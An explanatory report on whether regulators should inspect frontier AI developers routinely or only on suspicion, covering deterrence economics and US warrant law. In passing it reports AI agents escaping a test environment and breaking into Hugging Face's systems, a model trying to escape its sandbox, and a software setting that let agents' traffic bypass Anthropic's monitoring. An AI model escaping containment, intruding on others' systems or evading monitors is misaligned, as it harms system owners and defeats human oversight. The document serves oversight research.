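# Suspicion-Triggered and Routine Inspection of AI Developers

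## Kinds of inspection and what a regulator of AI developers cannot see

An inspection is an examination of a firm's records, systems or premises by a public authority or by experts acting for it. Tax offices, environmental agencies and medicines regulators have relied on inspections for decades. Governments are now working out how to inspect frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They must decide whether officials may examine these companies routinely or only once they have grounds to suspect wrongdoing.

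A regulator that may inspect an AI developer only on suspicion needs evidence before it can begin, but the developer holds most of that evidence in its test results, logs of what its models did, unreleased models and security records. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe a situation where "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel". Normally a regulator first establishes that an activity falls within its jurisdiction, then demands disclosure, then assesses compliance. When a company uses a model only internally, the first step already requires facts that the regulator has no power to demand until that step is complete, such as how much computing power went into training, what the model can do and what the staff use it for. One US federal bill of 2025 would let officials obtain code, training data and model weights (the numbers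 that make up a trained model) on request, but officials would still have to know which developers to ask.

### The kinds of inspection

A routine inspection needs no sign of wrongdoing. It is scheduled if it comes at a fixed interval or stage that the firm can foresee, such as every spring or before each model release, and random if the regulator draws the firm or the date by lot. A suspicion-triggered inspection, which medicines regulators call "for-cause", requires specific grounds to suspect a violation or a danger. The grounds threshold is the strength of evidence the law requires before such an inspection can begin.

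Targeting means using predicted risk to choose which developers to inspect. A regulator may target a developer because it is large, new, or working on models with strong hacking skills, without evidence that the developer has done anything wrong.

Suppose a law requires developers to keep logs of everything their AI agents do on company systems. Under a schedule, inspectors read the logs every March. Under a lottery, they visit a developer chosen at random and ask for last week's logs. Under targeting, they start with the developer that runs the most agents. Under a suspicion rule, they inspect only after a sign of a violation, such as an engineer reporting that somebody switched the logging off.

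Some reviews are not obviously either scheduled or triggered by suspicion. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses "event-based" reviews, which start when an event agreed in advance occurs, such as a jump in a model's capabilities or the failure of a safety control. A jump in capabilities is no sign of misconduct, so a review that follows one is a scheduled inspection tied to a stage of development. A failed control, however, may well be grounds for suspicion.

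Third-party audits are easy to confuse with inspections. An independent private body carries out the audit, and the examined firm often chooses and pays it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for such auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims using deep access to non-public information. Even with that access, an auditor can lack authority, because the access comes from a contract. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own evaluators and, according to two people familiar with the talks, seeking significant control over what those evaluators could publish, even though both companies had publicly endorsed editorial independence. Developers can also stop giving access. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to give its latest model to a British AI safety institute for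 testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

The other tool is the request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers without an inspection. It takes the regulator little effort and can produce detailed internal information, but the firm's own staff find the documents and write the answers. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that banks tend to game their supervisors' stress tests, and predicts that AI firms will have considerable leeway to manipulate what they share.

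### Five separate choices

Calling an inspection "routine" or "suspicion-triggered" specifies only the grounds for it. The designers of an inspection regime also have to decide which firms to inspect, when, with how much notice and with what access, and they can combine these choices fairly freely. For example, a random inspection can come with a month's warning, and a suspicion-triggered one can be either unannounced or by appointment.

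Charnock and colleagues say that periodic reviews are easy to plan and let evaluators compare findings over time, but warn that a developer could use the advance notice to curate documents or coach staff. One way to avoid this is to make routine inspection continuous. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and American bank examiners keep a permanent presence at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets.

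The information inspectors can access is the choice most likely to determine whether an inspection finds anything. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sorts the information an auditor might receive into structural, procedural, operational and technical. Structural information, such as governance documents, is the least sensitive to share and shows what the company intends to do. But an auditor cannot test whether the company's controls work in practice without operational information.

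How much access an inspector needs depends on what the inspector is looking for. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated audits while varying three things: how far the auditor could see into a model's internal layers, how many queries the auditor could make, and how much computing capacity the auditor's detection tool had. Extra queries and capacity helped more than deeper access when the task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. Deeper access was decisive, however, in catching a developer who passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. Both experiments used small classifiers, which are very different from frontier models, but the result suggests that inspectors who doubt a firm's honesty have the most reason not to rely on a model's outputs alone.

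Strong grounds for an inspection do not guarantee broad access. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so it was clear that something had gone wrong. Yet the only outside investigation, as Goyal and colleagues describe it, consisted of three researchers working at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They had six days, extended from the two originally planned. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. This was a voluntary arrangement with private evaluators. An inspector with legal powers might have obtained more access, but only if the law had specified those powers separately from the grounds for using them.

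### Hidden facts and hidden conduct

Information asymmetry exists when a firm knows facts about its conduct or risks that the regulator does not. Economists usually call its two forms hidden information and hidden action.

First, a regulator may not know the facts, above all what a model can do. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced offensive hacking skills, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its public announcement. That delay does not imply misconduct, because developers commonly spend weeks or months testing a new model internally. During that time, they know about a capability that the authorities may not know about.

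The second form concerns behaviour, such as whether the developer ran the tests it promised, kept its monitoring on, or restricted its agents as its policy requires. In a subtler case described by Brundage and colleagues, outsiders reading a published evaluation cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

Facts about a model and the conduct of its developer call for different remedies. A regulator can learn what a model can do by testing it, or by requiring a report and spot-checking it. Testing will not reveal whether the company skipped a safety review in June. For that, an inspector needs records made at the time or a conversation with the people who were there, because a written assurance is only as reliable as its author is honest. Conduct can also change soon after an inspection ends. The facts can too, to a lesser extent, because companies keep retraining internal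 models and connecting them to new tools. A test result from January may describe a system that no longer exists by March.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can see quite a lot of a frontier developer's work. Anyone with an account can probe its released models, and users, academics, journalists and competitors do so constantly, whether or not the company cooperates. Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the risks they look for and the safeguards they promise, and system cards, which report test results for a particular model. Developers can be frank in these cards. Anthropic disclosed in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model tried to escape its sandbox, a sealed test environment, in 1.5% of runs of an experiment designed so that the task was impossible without escaping. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports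 that figure and cites sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes of problematic model behaviour, many of them not yet public.

| Subject | In view | Inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Released models | Unreleased models, and versions saved partway through training |
| Tests | Results the developer chooses to publish | Failed or abandoned tests, full transcripts |
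| Use | Products and what customers do with them | What the company's own agents work on, with what permissions and supervision |
| Safeguards | Published frameworks and policies | Security logs, gaps in monitoring, exceptions to policy |
| Staff | Public statements | Objections raised in meetings and internal messages |

Internal use is the hardest of these to judge from outside. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list questions an outsider would want answered, including how long internal models run without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to get a model to consistently fool its monitors. Testing a public chatbot will not answer these questions. Kwon and Casper observe that a model kept inside the company gives off none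 of the signals that a released product gives off through its users and critics.

A regulator sees somewhat more than the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct disclosure to private channels. Some of this is reasonable, since publishing details of security controls would help attackers as well as overseers. But where the law requires only a summary of a risk assessment, the regulator receives the company's account of the evidence but not the evidence itself, so it cannot independently check the account.

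Staff objections surface mostly through the press. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back. An official who read the article would have learned of a serious dispute at both companies, but would have had no named witness, document or particular model to ask about.

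### The two errors

A regulator with incomplete information may inspect a firm that has done nothing wrong or fail to inspect one that has. Raising the grounds threshold makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. A signal is any observation that changes how likely a violation seems, such as a complaint or an odd figure in a report. Suppose two of twenty developers are breaking a rule, and signals strong enough to justify an inspection appear at 60% of violators and 20% of compliant firms (the false alarm rate). On average, the regulator will inspect 1.2 violators and 3.6 compliant firms, and miss 0.8 violators. If the law required stronger evidence, the rates might fall to 30% and 5%. The regulator would then inspect only 0.9 compliant firms on average, but miss 1.4 violators.

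That trade depends on violations leaving some outward trace. If they leave none, signals are no more common at guilty firms than at innocent ones, say 5% at both. The regulator then still inspects 0.9 innocent firms on average and misses 1.9 of the two violators. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because the signals carry no information about which firms are guilty.

Inspections burden even developers that have done nothing wrong. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues list the engineering, security, legal and management time needed to host outsiders, the false alerts and disruption that live tests can cause, and the risk that the outsiders will take away trade secrets. Records that a company creates or hands over for a review may also end up in court, as happened when a judge ordered Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. Inspections also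 take up time that the regulator's few qualified people could have spent elsewhere.

Missed violations do more harm to other people. When an agent breaks out of a poorly secured test, the first victim is the owner of the system it enters. The developer may also suffer later. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". A firm that thinks an inspection was unjustified complains at once, while a missed violation goes unnoticed until it does damage, which gives a cautious agency a reason to inspect too little.

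### The best case for each regime

A grounds requirement protects firms from officials who pick targets out of spite, politics or curiosity, because the regulator must give a reason that the company can contest and a court can review. People outside industry also worry about abuse. Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* for giving officials standing access to company information outside the normal investigatory process, but still lists arbitrary decisions, deference to the industry and overzealous interference with useful innovation among the dangers. Wills adds that supervisors who hold company secrets become a target for hackers, which is a reason to collect less. Requiring suspicion also helps regulators use scarce expertise, since few people can competently examine a frontier developer's systems and it makes sense to send them where something seems to be wrong.

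Routine inspection can find violations that give no outward sign. It also shows inspectors what normal operation looks like, without which they can hardly recognise a departure from it. The closest thing to a trial at a frontier developer was a pilot in March 2026, which was not prompted by an incident. One staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. METR found that changing a single software setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring, a flaw it called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic had invited METR in, and the flaw broke no rule, so the episode is weak evidence of how a compulsory inspection would fare against a company with something to hide. But no complaint or incident report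 could have led a regulator to that setting, because Anthropic did not know about the problem either.

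## How the chance of inspection deters violations

Inspections can change the behaviour of firms that inspectors never visit. A developer tempted to skip a required safety test may run it anyway if a visit is likely enough and the penalty large enough. Since the 1960s, economists have studied how likely inspection must be and how large the penalty, first for crime and later for tax evasion and pollution. Their models are crude, but they make it possible to calculate when a regulator that inspects only on suspicion will deter violations.

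### Becker's condition

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated crime as an ordinary economic choice. A person commits an offence if the expected benefit is greater than what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. For a firm that cares only about its average profit, the condition is short. Call the gain from a violation g, the detection probability p and the penalty F. The firm keeps g either way and pays F if the regulator finds the violation, so violating is worth g − pF on average. The firm complies if

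pF > g.

If skipping a test saves $10 million and the regulator finds one in five such violations, the fine has to be more than $50 million to deter the violation.

Only the product of p and F matters here, so a 1% chance of a $1 billion fine deters as well as a 20% chance of a $50 million one. Inspectors cost money, whereas a fine transfers it, so Becker concluded that the cheapest policy against offenders who dislike risk, or are indifferent to it, is a detection probability close to zero and a very high penalty. Caltech's *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 article about the university's research on tax evasion, took this to its extreme by describing a truly efficient system in which the authorities would torture and hang tax cheats, and enforcement would cost little because few people would take the risk. But in the studies of American felonies that Becker cited, offences usually responded more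 to the probability of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. In his model this means that offenders like risk, so his own evidence did not favour rare but severe punishment.

Becker's condition takes the detection probability as given. But a regulator decides whether to inspect based partly on how likely it is to find a violation, and firms know this.

### The inspection game

Game theorists model the problem as a game between a regulator and a firm that choose at the same time. In this example, a violation earns the firm 1 and carries a fine of 5. An inspection costs the regulator 1. A violation does harm worth 10, all of which an inspection prevents. Fines go to the treasury, so they do not count in the regulator's payoffs.

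| | Firm complies | Firm violates |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator inspects | Regulator −1, firm 0 | Regulator −1, firm −4 |
| Regulator stays away | Regulator 0, firm 0 | Regulator −10, firm +1 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the firm is sure to comply, the regulator would rather save the cost of an inspection. But without inspections the firm would rather violate, which gives the regulator a reason to inspect, which gives the firm a reason to comply, and the cycle repeats. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

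That requirement determines both probabilities. If the regulator inspects with probability p, the firm expects to earn 1 − 5p by violating and 0 by complying. These are equal when p is 1/5, or g/F in general. If the firm violates with probability q, the regulator expects to lose 10q if it doesn't inspect and 1 if it does. These are equal when q is 1/10, or in general the cost of an inspection divided by the harm it prevents. So the regulator inspects 20% of the time and the firm violates 10% of the time.

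The fine appears only in the formula for inspections, so if a legislature doubles it to 10, inspections fall from 20% to 10% and violations stay the same. If a higher fine led firms to comply more often, inspectors would find fewer violations, and the regulator would cut inspections until violating became profitable again. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) applied this kind of model to criminals and the police.

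*Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) calls the result misleading, partly because the two sides' payoffs are not independent. Tax enforcement is a clear example. If the regulator in the table kept the fines, a higher fine would increase its gain from each violation it caught, and raising the fine from 5 to 10 would cut violations from about 7% to 5%. An agency that doesn't keep the fines has no such incentive, so the result still holds for it, as long as it decides case by case whether an inspection is worthwhile.

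The number of violations in such a game also doesn't depend on how many firms are willing to cheat. *The Tax Compliance Game*, by Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, divided taxpayers into habitual compliers and strategic players who lie when it pays. According to Caltech, increasing the share of strategic players in the simplest version changed neither the number of audits nor the number of lies. The tax office wanted to audit more, so each strategic player lied less often, and the two effects cancelled out.

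### Committing to a rate in advance

A regulator can avoid this equilibrium by giving up the freedom to decide case by case. Suppose it announces that it will inspect with a probability of 21%, draws lots, and keeps to the result. Violating now earns the firm 1 − 5 × 0.21, or −0.05, so the firm complies. The regulator loses 0.21 on average, compared with 1 in the mixed equilibrium. It inspects about as often as before, but the firm no longer violates.

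This is called inspector leadership. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) traces it to work by Maschler in 1966 and proves the result for any game in which the two sides' preferences form a cycle around the payoff table, as they do here, and the inspector does better when the firm complies. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995), a survey of a field that grew out of arms control, describes leadership as a natural fit for inspection. An inspector can announce a plan in public, whereas a firm with a legal duty to comply can hardly announce that it intends to break the law.

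The announcement has to cover the whole period in which a violation is possible. Von Stengel analyses an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods and a firm that can count the visits. If the inspector has one inspection for four quarters, and a firm considering a single violation would lose four times the gain if caught, von Stengel's formula gives a 1/8 chance of a visit in the first quarter. If the inspector has not yet come, the chance is 1/7 in the second quarter and 1/6 in the third, and the visit is certain in the fourth. The firm complies until the inspection is over, then violates. A developer that knows it has had its visit for the year is in the same position, which is a reason to keep some chance of a second visit.

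A regulator will find it harder to keep a promise to inspect at random than to make one. If it has deterred everybody, it spends its money on visits that find nothing, and a finance ministry will eventually question the spending. An inspector whose promotion depends on catching violators also has a reason to abandon random selection and visit the firms they suspect. Di Porto and co-authors used Italian tax audits to estimate what an authority loses by decentralising enforcement instead of committing to a policy. Firms, too, cannot easily tell whether the regulator has kept its promise. As Pollrich (2017) points out in *Mediated audits*, it is extremely difficult to monitor whether somebody is following a random policy, since almost any run of visits is consistent with one. Von Stengel's model avoids this problem with a "roulette wheel" whose odds the firm can verify. A real regulator could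 hold the draw in public, or the legislature could write a minimum inspection rate into law.

### Inspecting only on suspicion

A suspicion rule makes an inspection depend on a signal, such as a complaint. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a firm with a signal is violating. In an illustrative population of 1,000 firms, far more than there are frontier developers, 10% are violating, and a signal appears at 30% of violators and 5% of compliant firms. That makes 30 signals from the 100 violators and 45 from the 900 compliant firms, so the probability that a firm with a signal is a violator is 30/75, or 40%.

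If the regulator inspects every firm with a signal and always finds the violation, the detection probability is 30%, and a fine of 3.3 times the gain is enough to deter. This takes 75 inspections, whereas inspecting firms at random would take 300 to give every violator the same chance of detection. Good signals therefore make deterrence possible with far fewer inspections, and advocates of routine inspection have to acknowledge this.

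Violators have an interest in weakening the signals, and might keep sensitive discussions off the record or let fewer people see the whole project. If concealment cuts the signal rate among violators from 30% to 6%, violators produce 6 signals, while compliant firms still produce 45. Suspicion after a signal drops to 6/51, or about 12%. A regulator free to act on such weak evidence could still deter violations with a fine of about 17 times the gain. But if the law sets a grounds threshold of 25%, no inspection may begin, so the detection probability is zero and no fine can deter violations.

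| Situation | Suspicion after a signal | Fine needed to deter, with a 25% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of firms violate, signal from 30% of them | 40% | 3.3 times the gain |
| 10% violate, concealment cuts the signal to 6% | About 12% | No fine is enough |
| 2% violate, signal from 30% of them | About 11% | No fine is enough |
| Random minimum of 20%, signals useless | Irrelevant | 5 times the gain |

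Violators also gain protection when other firms start complying, even if they hide nothing. If enforcement works and violations fall to 2%, there are 20 violators, which produce 6 signals at the original rate, and 980 compliant firms, which produce 49. The probability that a firm is violating, given a complaint, falls from 40% to 6/55, or about 11%. With fewer violators, any given signal is more likely to be a false alarm, and the regulator loses its grounds for inspecting.

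With the original signals, suspicion reaches the 25% threshold only if at least about 5% of firms are violating. When violations fall below that level, inspections stop, and firms that notice can start violating again. When violations rise above it, inspections resume. The threshold is meant to protect innocent firms, but it also prevents inspections from keeping the violation rate below about 5%, or about 22% with concealment.

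This conclusion depends on reading the threshold as a probability and on officials knowing roughly how common violations are. A court might instead ask only whether the complaint is specific and credible. The same complaint would then justify an inspection no matter how honest the industry had become. Concealment would still be a problem because it could keep anyone from making a complaint for the court to consider.

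A random minimum avoids both difficulties. If the regulator inspects 20% of firms at random, regardless of signals, a violator faces a 20% chance of detection, and a fine of 5 times the gain deters it. Hiding the outward signs no longer helps a violator avoid inspection, and neither does its competitors' good behaviour. This requires 200 inspections, most of them at compliant firms. Once deterrence succeeds, all of them are at compliant firms, which looks wasteful to the regulator, as it did to the regulator that committed to a rate in advance. A grounds threshold prohibits these inspections because they will probably find nothing, but deterrence depends on them.

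### When the firm's own report triggers the inspection

A signal can also come from what the firm tells the regulator. Economists study this as costly state verification, after Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification* (1979). In Townsend's setting, only an asset's owner knows what it has yielded, unless somebody pays to check. One solution is a simple loan, in which the lender pays for an examination only when the borrower claims to be unable to repay in full.

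Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde's *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework* (1985) applies the idea to taxes. It compares random audits with a cutoff rule, under which the tax office audits everyone who reports an income below a certain level and no one else. People whose true income is below the cutoff report it honestly, since they are certain to be audited. People with higher incomes may underreport, but only down to the cutoff. Reinganum and Wilde found that random audits never do better than the best cutoff rule and sometimes do worse. When taxes and fines are lump sums, a cutoff rule is the cheapest way to get truthful reports.

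The rule selects people for audit who have no reason to lie, so the audits bring in no extra money. The tax office must still carry them out, because richer taxpayers would otherwise start claiming to be poor. This is the commitment problem again, and the later model by Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde does not assume that the tax office can bind itself in advance.

Taxpayers who lie underreport their income, and a developer that wanted to avoid safety obligations would similarly underreport danger. To encourage honest reports, regulators would therefore inspect developers that report little danger. Regulators are instead inclined to focus on developers that report dangerous capabilities. This may be necessary to deal with the danger, but it also discourages developers from admitting to problems, which is why some regulators reward self-reporting.

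If the fine for a false report is large enough, the tax office need not audit every low report to deter lying. Suppose 60 developers report models below a legal danger line, and a false report carries a fine of more than five times what it saves. Checking 12 of the 60 at random deters lying as well as checking all of them, because the expected fine still exceeds the savings. Random auditing therefore does better than a rigid cutoff when the audits are drawn from the reports that a liar would want to file.

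Kim Border and Joel Sobel worked out a more complete version. In Caltech's description, their most efficient system audits taxpayers at random, with a probability that falls as reported income rises. It fines liars and gives a rebate to people whom an audit finds truthful, so honest taxpayers would welcome an audit. Border did not expect any tax code to include the rebates, because legislators were unlikely to pay people for obeying the law and it seemed unfair to pay only those randomly picked for an audit. More recent theory also combines reports with random audits. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) models a principal who distributes a good that all applicants want more of, but who can audit only some of them. The principal randomly selects applicants to audit from those whose claims exceed a cutoff.

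### Inspecting past violators more often

Fines are often capped, and if the cap is low enough, no realistic number of inspections can satisfy Becker's condition. Yet firms comply more than the condition predicts. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes 2000), a survey of the economics of enforcement, cites figures for Connecticut, where officials knew of 800 pollution violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases. The average penalty was $221, yet firms complied most of the time with rules that cost far more than that to obey.

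Harrington proposed an explanation in 1988 in which the regulator puts firms into two groups according to their record. It rarely inspects the lenient group and punishes violations there lightly or not at all, but it moves violators to the strict group. It inspects the strict group often and imposes the maximum fine for violations, but a firm that passes an inspection has a chance of moving back. A firm in the strict group therefore complies both to avoid the fine and to return to the lenient group. Economists call this extra incentive "leverage".

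Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the scheme on 114 students. In one condition, complying cost 200 experimental dollars per round. The lenient group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, and the strict group a 50% chance and a fine of 300. The expected fine in the strict group was 150, less than the cost of complying, so by Becker's condition students would violate in every round. But a student in the strict group who was found complying at an inspection had a 90% chance of returning to the lenient group. After each round there was a 90% chance of another. Over the whole sequence, a student in the strict group who never complied could expect to pay 1,500 in fines. One who complied until released, and then violated again in the lenient group, could expect to pay about 880 in fines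 and compliance costs.

The students responded to leverage, though far less sharply than the theory predicted. In the strict group, 37% of decisions were violations, compared with a predicted 0%. When the chance of getting out was only 10%, 49% were violations, compared with a predicted 100%. In the lenient group, 89% were violations, compared with a predicted 100%.

The scheme's weakness is that it tolerates violations among firms in good standing in order to get some compliance from a low fine. With these numbers, a perfectly calculating firm would spend 69% of its time in the lenient group and would violate the rule the whole time it was there. That may be acceptable when the violation is slightly exceeding a limit on an ordinary pollutant, but it is much harder to accept when the violation is leaving the weights of a dangerous model unprotected.

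The theory has other weaknesses. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, found that Harrington's results depend heavily on all firms being identical and on the regulator knowing what compliance costs them. A stricter variant adds a third group that firms can never leave. Cason and Gangadharan note that if inspectors sometimes mistake a compliant firm for a violator, every firm eventually ends up in that group, and the regulator has to inspect every firm in every period. The basic idea of following up on violators has more support than the exact scheme, and environmental regulators do seem to watch firms more closely for a while after catching them.

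### Where the assumptions fail

These models all assume that a firm weighs the odds and decides whether to commit a violation, but some violations involve no decision. In its pilot, METR found a setting that let agents bypass Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic did not know about the setting, so no fine could have deterred the flaw. Fines can still give a company a reason to look for such flaws, but their effect is less direct than in Becker's condition. Even a deliberate violation may be the work of a team with a deadline rather than of the shareholders who would pay the fine. Heyes points out that a penalty on shareholders is useful only if they can influence the employees concerned.

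Other firms comply even when violating would be more profitable. Studies of reporting find that some firms would keep filing honest reports without any enforcement, which Heyes takes as evidence that part of the population is simply honest. Coercion may weaken their motivation to be honest. The laboratory results suggest that a regulator should set the inspection rate well above the break-even point, because people respond gradually to incentives. If a firm would be indifferent between complying and violating at a 20% inspection rate, announcing a 21% rate is enough in theory but probably not in practice.

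Inspections can also miss violations. If an inspector who visits a violating firm finds the violation only half the time, a 20% inspection rate gives a 10% chance of detection, and the fine has to be 10 times the gain from violating. Inspectors may examine only a sample of the firm's records, so a short visit can easily find violations less often than that. False alarms weaken deterrence too, because a firm that risks punishment while complying has less to gain from complying. If inspectors always catch violators but also wrongly penalise one in ten of the compliant firms they inspect, the fine at a 20% inspection rate must rise from 5 to about 5.6 times the gain. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, conclude that under reasonable assumptions, an inspector who announces the procedures in advance can still induce legal behaviour when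 false alarms are possible.

Firms can influence the chance that an inspection finds a violation. A factory can surround one illegal outlet with many legal ones, or buy land to keep inspectors' sensors at a distance. In a model by Heyes, firms spend more on being hard to inspect when inspections are more frequent, and less when inspections are more thorough, so more frequent inspections can increase pollution. Heyes concludes that regulators should favour fewer and more thorough inspections than simpler models suggest. How hard a firm is to inspect seems more relevant than the inspection rate alone for AI developers, whose records are mostly digital and whose own engineers decide what the systems log.

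A fine deters only if the firm expects to pay it. Companies can contest penalties, and the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency once complained that four out of every five of the agency's decisions ended up in court. Statutes cap fines, and no company can pay more than it has. Heyes describes large corporations moving their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets, so that fines cannot be collected from the parent. Regulators must inspect more often to make up for these limits. If the largest fine they can collect is twice the gain from a violation, they must detect at least half of all violations. If it is smaller than the gain, even detecting every violation will not deter the firm, unless regulators can also take away the gain or stop the firm from operating.

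A flat maximum fine also does nothing to limit the size of a violation once a firm has decided to commit one, because the size depends on how steeply the penalty rises with it. If a minor breach of a testing rule already brings the maximum fine, a developer that has committed one faces no larger fine for skipping the tests altogether.

In the payoff table, an inspection stopped the violation before it did any harm. *Commitment versus Flexibility* considers similar offences, where finding the offender repairs the damage, and examines whether the authorities should commit to a policy or respond to the violations that actually occur. An inspection cannot prevent or undo some harms, such as a theft of model weights that has already happened. In such cases, the regulator loses 11 if it inspects a violating firm (10 from the harm and 1 from the visit) and 10 if it stays away. A regulator deciding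 case by case would therefore never inspect, and the firm would always violate. Committing to a 21% inspection rate would still deter the firm, so commitment is most valuable when the harm is irreversible.

But the chance of inspection would deter only the firms that calculate correctly. Becker asked how many offences a society should permit, given what it costs to prevent them, and for most offences the answer is more than zero. When a single violation could do enormous damage, however, the few that still occur through error, haste or a bad bet may account for most of the expected harm, and punishing the firm afterwards would not undo it. This is a reason to inspect before any step that a developer cannot reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, even though the developer will then know when the inspectors are coming.

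## Legal grounds for inspection and how often suspicion-based powers are used

A regulator needs legal authority to enter a company and read its records. American and European courts both expect officials to explain why they chose a particular company, but differ in which explanations they accept.

### Why the law demands grounds

Merchants in the American colonies resented British customs officers, who carried writs of assistance that let them search wherever they liked for smuggled goods. The Supreme Court in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) traced the Fourth Amendment largely to the colonists' experience of these writs. The amendment forbids unreasonable searches and allows warrants only on "probable cause". Given this history, the court concluded that the amendment protects businesses as well as homes.

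An official who can inspect a firm at will can punish it with frequent inspections, even if it has nothing to hide. A Los Angeles ordinance let police read hotels' guest registers on demand. The Supreme Court pointed out in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) that even if police searched a hotel ten times a day for three months and found nothing, the owner would still risk arrest by refusing the next search.

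Inspections also threaten trade secrets, which lose their value once a competitor learns them. A few pages on how a frontier developer trains its models could be worth a great deal to a rival, and an inspector who later joins that rival would still know what they contained. The developer's records also hold other people's secrets, since chatbot logs contain users' conversations. Hans (2018), in *Curing Administrative Search Decay*, warned that technology companies such as Uber and Airbnb were giving governments more data on individuals than ever under the guise of regulatory oversight.

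### A neutral plan instead of suspicion

In November 1963 a San Francisco housing inspector on a routine annual visit learned that Roland Camara was living in a part of a building where the permit apparently did not allow residential use. Camara refused three times to let inspectors in without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him for it. The Supreme Court held in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) that he had a right to insist on a warrant. Without one, an occupant cannot tell whether the inspection is necessary, how far it may go or whether the inspector has proper authority.

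Camara also argued that a judge should issue a warrant to inspect his home only if there was evidence of a violation there. The court held instead that a city has probable cause if it follows reasonable standards for choosing buildings, such as the time since the last inspection, the type of building or the condition of the area. One of its reasons was that many hazards, such as faulty wiring, can't be seen from the street, and even the occupant may not notice them.

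That reasoning fits AI developers well, as the flaw that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring shows. Under *Camara*, a regulator might obtain a warrant by showing that a year had passed since its last visit, or that the developer had trained a model above a legal threshold. But the court also relied on the fact that housing inspections were impersonal, did not look for evidence of crime and invaded privacy relatively little, whereas reading a research team's internal messages is more intrusive than inspecting a building.

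In September 1975, a federal workplace safety inspector arrived at Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. The owner asked whether anyone had complained, but nobody had, and the company had come up through the agency's selection process. The owner refused entry, and the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to three that the inspector needed a warrant. It added that the agency could get one without evidence against Barlow's by showing that it had chosen the company under a general plan based on neutral criteria. The three dissenters thought a warrant without real probable cause made no sense, and would have allowed these inspections without a warrant.

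Lower courts have since accepted both lotteries and targeting as neutral plans. A Justice Department brief describes one warrant that involved the "random, nonarbitrary selection" of a steel company and another that relied on high injury rates in a category of manufacturing. A law that had officials inspect every frontier developer once a year, and draw one by lot each quarter for a second visit, would probably give a judge enough to issue a warrant. The US Constitution therefore does not force legislatures to require suspicion for regulatory inspections, and if Congress or a state lets officials inspect AI developers only on suspicion, that is a policy choice.

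The warrant application has to describe the inspection plan and explain why it covers the company. In *Barlow's* the government did neither, telling the judge only that the visit was part of an inspection programme. The Supreme Court also said that the scope of a search involving documents must be defined especially carefully. An AI inspection deals almost entirely with documents and data, so a warrant for "all records bearing on safety" would invite a challenge. A warrant limited to last week's agent logs and the monitoring system's current settings would be safer.

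Routine plans are also a poor justification for searches in criminal investigations. In May 2025, a federal court in Texas refused to issue an administrative warrant for a workplace immigration raid on a weaker showing than a criminal search warrant requires, according to Inside Privacy's *US District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use*. An AI regulator that already suspects a crime may therefore have to meet the standard for a criminal warrant, even if the developer is next on its inspection schedule.

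Officials need no warrant to observe what the public can, and presumably none to test a released model through an ordinary account. Employees may report what they observe at work, and the agency may use their reports. Getting information from a developer's cloud provider may be less simple. *Compute Monitoring*, a 2025 note in a Harvard law journal, argues that a provider required to search its customers' encrypted data could count as an agent of the government, so the Fourth Amendment would apply to its searches too. A duty to report only what the provider already knows would be easier to defend legally.

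### Closely regulated industries

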